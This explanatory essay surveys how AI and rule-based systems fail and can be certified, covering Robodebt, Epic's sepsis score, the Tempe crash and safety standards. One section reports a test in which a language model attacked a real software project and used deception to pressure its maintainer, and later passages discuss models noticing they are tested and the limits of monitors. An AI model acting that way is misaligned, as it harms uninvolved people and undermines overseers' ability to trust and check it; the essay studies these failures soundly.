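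McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually can't detect their own limits. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) uses the same word for machine learning. Cummings attributes this brittleness to a lack of top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in missing information. For instance, a driver can work out where a lane marking runs under snow, but a vision system that has learned to detect the marking's edges may lose it. Cummings adds that knowledge-based and expert reasoning supply the missing context. But MYCIN was brittle even though its rules came from experts, so learning from data can't be the only cause.

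### A man with an electric razor

Lenat, who had built EURISKO, began a project called Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that the project grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years.

In a television documentary, Lenat described how Cyc handled a man named Fred who was shaving. Cyc contained the assertion that people have no electrical parts, but it also treated the electric razor in Fred's hand as, in a sense, part of Fred. It detected the contradiction and asked whether Fred was still a person while shaving.

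Both pieces of knowledge are reasonable in most situations, but combining them caused the failure. It would presumably recur whenever a person held a phone or a drill. An engineer can fix it by separating what people hold from what they are made of, but 30 million assertions form about 450 trillion pairs, too many to check in advance.

The mistake was at least easy to see. Explicit statements can contradict one another, and a program can search for contradictions. The image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark contained no statement that watermarks aren't part of horses, so there was no contradiction for a program to find.

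### A simple rule that ran for four years

Neither of those examples involves harm to anyone. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, harmed hundreds of thousands of people with a much simpler rule. Its decisions came from explicit rules, as an expert system's do, though few people would call the scheme intelligent. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, called it "a system of business rules" and extremely rigid, in passages quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

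A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. The scheme relied on spreading that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging puts the income at $1,000 in every fortnight. To keep the numbers simple, let the benefit be $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. While out of work, the person was entitled to the full $600. On the averaged figures the entitlement is only $150, so the program calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450 = $5,850, even though the person owes nothing.

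The same rule is harmless for people with a steady income but fails when earnings are irregular. People who move in and out of work are also the people likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

The rule affected everyone whose income the scheme averaged. According to the Commission's totals, reported by China Daily (2025), the scheme raised A$1.7 billion in wrongful debts against 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The class action covered a wider group of about 648,000, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Staff who reviewed each case might have caught many of the errors, but the Commission found that there was no meaningful human intervention in calculating the debts or notifying people of them during the scheme's online phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*,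 2023).

Anyone can do the calculation above on paper. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

The delay had little to do with technical difficulty. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator, quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes on dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Holmes also found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner, the appeals tribunal and the office that coordinates government legal services had not effectively hindered the scheme. The people who objected to the rule had no power to change it. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission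 into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including one to open business rules and algorithms to independent experts, since a rule gets little outside checking if only its owners can read it.

Repairing the damage has taken much longer than stopping the calculation, which took one decision. In 2020 the government agreed to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A first settlement paid about $112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who asked for an individual assessment can expect payment from mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

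The Commission expected that more complex AI could do even worse than Robodebt, because it can act faster and on a larger scale and its failures are harder to trace. This is a forecast rather than a finding about Robodebt, whose rule already operated faster than any of the checks on it.

### A warning that came after the doctor's

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. The software included the Epic Sepsis Model, which produced a warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a fixed-feature model, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Epic fitted it to about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

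*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. A random patient with sepsis scored higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

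Hospitals choose the score threshold that triggers an alert. At the threshold Wong and colleagues tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It still produced alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the group for whom a warning would have been most useful.

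These figures show that the model performed badly, but not why. One possible cause is the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so in old records an order predicts sepsis well. But when nobody suspects an infection yet, there is no order for the model to use.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the model on more than 77,000 stays, again at Michigan. The model scored about 87% on predictions from the whole stay, 62% on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test for infection. It apparently got much of its accuracy from signs that doctors were already acting. This resembles a shortcut, except that the cue may still be present when the model is in use, but it arrives too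 late to help.

Every hospital with the standard version had the same weights, so one choice of inputs could affect all of them. The harm is hard to estimate because doctors and nurses also watch for sepsis without the score. A logistic regression is easy to inspect for people who have access to it, and a reviewer with the list of inputs could have questioned the use of antibiotic orders, just as a reviewer could question a column naming the hospital in a pneumonia model. But the sepsis model was proprietary, and hospitals had adopted it widely before outsiders published much about its performance.

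In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. Wong and colleagues' figures therefore describe the older version. Engineers could name each change to the labels, features and training data, but they still had to refit the model, and hospitals had to test it again.

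### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Cummings lists computer vision among the contributing factors. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a more detailed account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), including a timeline of what the system computed.

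| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unidentified object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unidentified object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unidentified object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
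| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Its labels for her kept changing, and the timeline doesn't show why. A person beside a bicycle may have been rare in the training data, or the car's sensors may have supplied poor information in the dark.

The software also stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the label changed, so its predictions treated someone who had been crossing steadily for several seconds as a new object with no history. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk either. Engineers had made both choices. A program that kept the earlier positions could have predicted a crossing without settling on any label.

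Engineers had also written the logic for emergencies. When the system detected a dangerous situation, it delayed braking for one second, because false alarms had been a problem and the human operator was supposed to step in. After the delay, it would brake at full strength only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gradually and sound an alert. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so 0.2 seconds remained when the delay ended.

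A rough calculation shows how much that logic mattered. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour (19.2 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (17 miles per hour), instead of the actual 39 miles per hour. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so 17 is somewhat too low. But with the same braking at the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car would have stopped in less than 30 of the roughly 110 metres available.

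The NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road, not the classifier or the braking rule. It named Uber's inadequate safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's automated system was driving.

The timeline exists because the car recorded what its software computed, which in this case let investigators see the misclassifications afterwards. Nobody had acted on the weakness beforehand. The rule about discarding earlier positions applied to every object whose label changed, in every car with the same software.

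Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In a simulation with the recorded sensor data, the new version identified Herzberg correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber had improved both the perception software and the rules, the simulation can't separate the effects of the two repairs.

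Cummings describes another crash in which learned perception may have played no part. A truck backed slowly into a driverless shuttle behind it. The truck's driver had expected the shuttle to back up too, but the shuttle had no rule for this situation and couldn't drive in reverse. Like MYCIN, the shuttle failed because its designers had left something out.

### A model that could describe the harm

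In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5. During the test the model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

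Unlike MYCIN, which had no information about death, Mythos 5 had the relevant information, at least in a form it could use to answer a question. But that information didn't reliably affect what it did during a task. The replays are evidence against simple ignorance of the target as the cause of the attacks, but they don't show what the cause was. It might have been a strong tendency to complete the assigned task, the way the instructions framed the task, or habits that training had rewarded in other settings.

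The test conditions were unusual because the model had internet access and the testers had switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour. Customers use the model with the same weights but different instructions, tools and safeguards.

This fault was visible only in the model's actions, because a tester who had only asked the model questions would often have received a reassuring answer. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

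Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may behave better in general, or only in situations that look like tests, and the replays alone can't show which.

A sepsis score can't have this fault, since its only output is a number. The mismatch can only occur in a system that can both carry out an action and answer questions about it. Large language models can do both because they handle a wide range of tasks. It isn't clear that the mismatch requires learned features, though. A rule-based program could also contain correct safety advice that its planning rules never use.

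### Surveys of faults in the code

Researchers have collected large numbers of routine faults. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues read 1,059 items from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, and Stack Overflow, where they ask one another for help. All the items concerned software built with TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three standard toolkits for neural networks. They also interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers, and grouped the faults by hand.

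The resulting scheme has five main branches: the model's structure, the format of its inputs and internal arrays, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the toolkit's functions. The training branch is the most varied and includes poor data, unsuitable loss functions and badly chosen settings such as the step size. A follow-up survey asked 21 other developers about 15 kinds of fault. For 13 of the 15, at least half of the developers had encountered that kind of fault.

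Some of these faults can occur in any program, such as passing an array of the wrong shape to a function, which usually stops the program at once. Others, such as a poor loss function or wrongly labelled data, can spoil any learned model. Only a layered model can have badly chosen layers. The survey covered only deep learning software, so it does not show how much of what goes wrong there is specific to deep learning.

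An older survey, *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Machine Learning Systems* (Thung et al., 2012), covers projects from before deep learning became widespread. It sorts bugs from three open-source tools for data mining, text search and language processing. The largest group, 22.6%, was mistakes in the algorithms or their implementation. The two surveys use different categories, so subtracting the older percentages from the newer ones would not show what deep learning added.

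Both collections also depend on what programmers chose to write down. A programmer whose code crashes can post the error message and ask for help, but a network that has learned to rely on a watermark still scores well on its test, so its developer has no reason to ask. Surveys of code repositories therefore probably undercount the failures that are hardest to see.

### Reports on medical devices

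Manufacturers and hospitals report problems with medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. They read each report and coded whether the problem lay in the device or in how people used it, what contributed to it, and what the consequences were.

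The device was at fault in 93% of the reports and the way it was used in the other 7%. Problems with the data entering the device, such as an image that was of poor quality before any algorithm analysed it, contributed to 82% of the events. Harm occurred in 16% of the events, and another 66% involved hazards that could have caused harm. Problems with how the device was used were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself.

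That ratio compares only reported events, so it doesn't show that using such a device is four times as dangerous as a technical fault in it. People may be more likely to report a mistake in use when it hurts a patient than when it is harmless.

The large share of data problems is more useful for deciding where to look. Poor input can cause errors in a hand-written rule, a logistic regression or a deep network, so a hospital that replaced one type of model with another would still have most of these problems. However, the coding did not compare the types, and the reports seldom contain enough technical detail to compare them.

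Recalls are another source of failure records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common reason. A recall can concern a cable, a display or an ordinary software bug rather than the device's AI, and the FDA's category of AI-enabled devices doesn't separate deep networks from simpler learned models.

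### Why the totals can't rank the categories

Suppose a database holds 100 failure reports about rule-based systems and 50 about deep networks. If the rule-based systems made 10 million decisions and the networks made 1 million, the rates are 10 and 50 reports per million decisions, so the networks failed five times as often. If the usage figures were reversed, the rule-based systems would have failed 20 times as often. The collections of reports and recalls don't include the number of decisions, so these rates can't be calculated from them. The number of devices is a poor substitute, because a hospital may use one device thousands of times a day and leave another unused.

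Reporting is uneven too. A death on a public road brought in federal investigators with access to the car's data. A Royal Commission examined Robodebt after years of complaints and a class action. Michigan Medicine could test the sepsis model because it had its patients' records and researchers who wanted to check it. A faulty score at a small hospital may never be reported publicly, whatever type of model produced it.

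The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories, covers more kinds of system, but journalists rarely learn how a product works internally. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) therefore has analysts record known technical causes separately from possible ones. This keeps plausible guesses from being counted as known causes, but it also leaves many incidents without an established cause.

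Even with complete technical records, sorting incidents by type of model would hide some of the causes of failure. If each incident had only one label, the Tempe crash would probably be labelled "deep learning". That label would leave out the discarded tracking history, the one-second delay and the rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable, all of which engineers had specified.

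## Whether faults can be found, repaired and certified

The investigators in Tempe identified which parts of a car's software had failed only after someone had died. Hospitals, engineers and regulators want to find such faults before a system goes into use. Whether they can depends partly on the type of model and partly on whether outsiders are allowed to examine it.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset, a network gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

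The project also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules from the data. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

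Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the rule predicted their deaths correctly. Caruana (2022) later said in a talk that such a model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, as a negative weight on asthma. The researchers were sure that the networks had learned it too, though they had inferred this rather than tested it. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression.

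If a network has a named input for asthma, a tester can check its effect by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the predictions. But somebody has to suspect asthma first. The readable rule was useful because it revealed a problem nobody had been looking for.

### A model that doctors could edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model of the form

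log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve, learned from the data, that turns one feature, such as age, into a number of points. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. A doctor can read each curve as a graph and each pair as a coloured map. The model had 56 such terms and scored 85.8%, slightly above logistic regression (84.3%) and a random forest (84.6%), so in this case making the model readable did not make it less accurate.

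Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model as well. Suppose its term is −0.5 and a patient's other terms give a risk of 10.9%. With asthma, the prediction falls to 6.9%. Setting the term to zero brings it back to 10.9% without changing any other term. Zero is probably still too low, since asthma patients who don't get intensive care are likely to be at higher risk than other patients. A doctor has to choose the right number because it can't be estimated from the data, in which these patients usually did get that care.

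The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains that the old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, although the network had probably learned both patterns. A readable model therefore reveals only the patterns it uses, and another model trained on the same data may use others.

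Large models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues built a similar model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study one by one, so they ranked the terms by how much each added to a particular patient's score. The ranking explains a single prediction well, but a harmful term that affects few patients could still go unread for a long time.

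### Rudin's case for readable models

Many researchers have tried to explain a black-box model by adding a second, simpler model. Rudin (2018) argues against this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If the simpler model matched the black box on every input, the black box would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the simpler model is wrong on some inputs, and a user can't tell which ones.

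An explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reason for them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American criminal records. An explanatory model could therefore use race to reproduce the predictions of a risk score that does not use it, and a defendant would get a false account of the decision.

Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and then correcting the data and features improved the predictions by more than that.

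Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had about the same error rates. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

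With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of items wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three items.

Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Secrecy can hide a fault in a simple formula as effectively as complexity can in a deep network, as hospitals that used Epic's logistic regression model for sepsis discovered.

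Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features. She wrote before tabular foundation models appeared, so a team should measure the difference in accuracy on its own data. The usual reply is that images and language don't come with meaningful features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a reader can learn little from any single one.

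Some of the 46 features in the pneumonia data, such as a collapsed lung, came from a chest X-ray. The readable model used a list of named findings that had already been taken from the X-ray. If a deep network produces that list, a doctor can still read the model's final formula, but any mistake about the lung happens inside the network, and the formula won't explain it.

Rudin acknowledges deep learning's large lead in computer vision and proposes making the networks themselves partly readable, for example by having a model decide new cases by comparing them with earlier ones. A user could then see which earlier case the model matched to the new one. But the model would still learn its measure of similarity, which could depend on a watermark. No readable model comes close to a large language model on open-ended text, so Rudin's advice to use the readable alternative doesn't help there.

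### From a requirement to a test

Safety engineers look for faults systematically instead of relying on a reader to notice an odd rule. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual process. Engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how severe and how frequent each would be, and set a level of risk that society will tolerate. They turn this into requirements, then a design, then code. They then test the code against the design and the whole system against the requirements.

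For example, a lift's doors must stay locked while the lift is moving. The design assigns this requirement to a function that reads a speed sensor, a few lines of code implement the function, and a test feeds in a speed above zero and checks the lock. A reviewer can find the code and test for any requirement, and can check which requirement any line of code serves.

The general standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, grades functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The National Academies' examples are traffic lights at level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls at level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy and stricter testing.

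Testing alone could never justify the highest safety levels. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours (roughly 340,000 years) without a failure. Nobody does this for conventional software either. Much of the confidence in conventional software comes from being able to trace requirements to code and tests.

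Machine learning breaks this connection at the start, because no engineer can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels. Labelled photographs replace the written requirement. If few of them show people pushing bicycles, a reviewer has no written requirement to question.

Requirements also cannot be traced to the code that runs a deep network, which consists mostly of multiplication and addition and can be identical for a pedestrian detector and a lipstick detector. The two detectors differ in their weights, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. Testers often measure thoroughness by the share of a program's lines and branches that the tests have run. This measure is a poor guide for a deep network, because processing a single photograph can run nearly all of its code.

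Assurance of a network therefore depends more on testing, even though each test provides weaker evidence. The National Academies report points out that it is hard to tell which inputs the training data cover, because raw photographs are all far apart from one another, and that current methods have difficulty recognising an input unlike anything in training. It compares a 5% error rate on ImageNet, which is considered excellent, with the rates below one in a billion expected of critical subsystems under safety standards. The ImageNet figure counts mistakes per picture, whereas safety engineers usually count failures per hour, and a car gets many pictures of the same pedestrian. But the extra pictures help less than one might hope, because a system can mislabel the same pedestrian repeatedly, as happened in Tempe.

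Adding a second network has a similar limit. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If the second misses 30% of the people the first misses, both fail about once in 3,300 cases. Neural networks' mistakes tend to overlap, so engineers have to measure the overlap before they count a second network as a backup.

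Simpler learned models are easier to check and certify. Suppose a plant fits an alarm to old records and gets the rule "sound the alarm if 0.2 × temperature − 0.1 × flow is above 10". Nobody specified those weights, but an engineer can still prove that the alarm always sounds above 90 degrees as long as the flow stays between 0 and 50, because the score must then be more than 18 − 5 = 13. All machine learning lacks such a specification, but proofs get harder as models get larger and as their inputs correspond less closely to things an engineer can name.

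### Expert systems without a specification

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) says that engineers can mostly check software based on symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic, with standard techniques, but can't do this for software based on machine learning. Expert systems can be an exception among symbolic systems because they may have no separate document that defines the right advice for every case. A reviewer can trace the code to a rule, but can trace the rule only to a specialist's judgement.

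For example, MYCIN advised treating cholera with only an antibiotic. Checking the code against the rules would not have caught this mistake, because there was no requirement that the patient survive long enough for the drug to work.

A rule-based system can also lack a specification, but the rest of the process still works, because a reviewer can see which rules produced a piece of advice and search for inputs that no rule covers.

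### Which AI existing standards can handle

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed these problems in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II is technology that existing standards don't fully cover, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
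- Class III is technology for which no such set of methods is known.

TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level, which ranges from AI that is part of a safety function to AI that can't affect safety. A Class III network that recommends music in a car is therefore a much smaller problem than one in the brakes.

These classes don't match the nested categories of AI, machine learning and deep learning. TR 5469's introduction gives the example of a model based on a known scientific relationship between inputs and outputs, which can be transparent and complete enough to meet existing safety requirements. Fitting such a model to data wouldn't change that. A small learned formula like the plant alarm could therefore qualify for Class I, while a large rule base that nobody can analyse might not.

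Ladkin criticises the scheme's underlying picture of an AI system, not its three classes. In TR 5469, a model holds knowledge, and an algorithm uses it to produce an output such as a prediction. Engineers can often treat the algorithm as ordinary software. Ladkin's counterexample is an experimental NASA fighter jet whose flight controls included a neural network that kept adapting during flight. Its output was a set of commands to the aircraft's control surfaces, and those commands changed the sensor readings it received next. The learned part was inside the controller, so engineers couldn't certify the controller as ordinary software and confine their doubts to a separate model.

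TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can only give guidance. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples, but it was still a draft in 2025. As a technical specification, it can include requirements that a company must meet to claim conformity.

Carmakers already work with more specific standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as designed but meet a situation they can't handle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including its training data and the monitoring of vehicles in use. A detector that fails to recognise a person beside a bicycle may have no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, so the two later documents are more relevant to it.

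The main finding of the National Academies report is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures and will have to reconcile them. Some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning. The report also criticises machine learning researchers for seeming ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks.

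### What European law counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble names two ways to build one: learning from data and reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. It excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules that people alone have defined.

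In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on this definition, with examples that make it clearer what the definition covers. The guidelines aren't binding, and the courts make the final interpretation.

| System | AI under the guidelines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learns from data |
| Medical expert system | Yes | It reasons from encoded expert knowledge |
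| Chess program with a hand-written search and scoring rule | No | It uses a classical heuristic |
| Forecast that always repeats the past average | No | It applies a basic statistical rule |
| Program that sorts a database by fixed criteria | No | It only processes data |

The definition thus covers an old expert system but not a conventional chess program, although people wrote the rules of both. Regression is harder to classify. The Commission excluded linear and logistic regression, in a passage about mathematical optimisation, because it considers them basic data processing. But a spam filter that uses logistic regression also learns from labelled emails. The wording leaves unclear whether the definition would cover a model like Epic's sepsis score.

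A system can therefore do great harm and still fall outside the definition. Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside it, because people had defined the whole calculation. For systems inside the definition, most of the Act's duties depend on the system's purpose rather than how it works, so a deep network and an expert system with the same medical purpose can face the same requirements.

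### How well anyone can read a network

Certifying a deep network would be much easier if engineers could read it as Caruana and colleagues read their graphs. Anthropic's interpretability team had the long-term aim of making this possible by breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

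In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team explain that the team had reported a similar change a year earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes some of the disappointments of 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to represent God could also respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

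Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the language model being studied. One copy learns to turn a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the original numbers. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it in its output.

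This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the second copy could learn to decode a phrase whose ordinary meaning is misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude with independent methods.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but according to Lindsey the monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are increasingly needed because models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

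Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of those tasks but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million tasks, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Such a monitor could still be very useful to investigators. But a certifier needs evidence that a dangerous behaviour is absent, and a monitor's failure to find it is only weak evidence of that.

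### Editing, refitting and retraining

Once a fault is found, someone still has to work out how to remove it. In Rudin's three-rule list, the first rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, and the third predicts one for anyone with more than three earlier offences. If a court deletes the first rule, the prediction changes for a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences but not for one with four, because the third rule now applies to him. The court can work out both consequences by reading the list. Reading a large rule base this way takes far longer, and people make mistakes, but a program can list the affected cases.

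A weight is nearly as easy to edit, as the asthma term shows. Refitting the model is less predictable. Suppose a linear score uses only asthma, with a weight of −1, and wheezing, and 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. If an engineer deletes the asthma column and refits the score, the weight on wheezing falls by 1 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.55. Much of the error moves to the wheezing column, where it also affects wheezing patients who don't have asthma. Setting the asthma weight to zero by hand, without refitting, avoids this.

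A neural network has no single asthma weight that can be set to zero. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to retrain one. Removing the asthma column lets other columns stand in for it, as in the linear score, but a network can combine many of them to infer asthma, and no one can tell by inspecting the network how much it has done so. Removing the asthma patients from the training data makes the network extrapolate their risk from other patients. Relabelling them as if they had died would raise their predicted risk, but it treats intensive care as equivalent to death.

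Engineers can also retrain part of a network. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest that retraining only the final layer may correct much of a network's reliance on a shortcut, provided the engineers already know what the false cue is. Engineers can also edit a finished network directly, but the edits can fall well short of a full repair, as Nadaf found when trying to remove a persona after fine-tuning.

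Retraining a language model to change its general behaviour is harder still, because engineers can't list every situation in which it should act differently. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model can therefore pass every test that resembles its corrective training and still show the fault in other situations.

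Sometimes the safest repair is to leave the network unchanged and add a rule outside it. A hospital could have added a hand-written rule that no pneumonia patient with asthma goes home without seeing a doctor, whatever the model predicts. Such a rule is easy to specify, trace and test, and it works as well with a logistic regression or an expert system as with a network. It would not have helped patients with chest pain, because nobody had yet thought to question their predicted risk.
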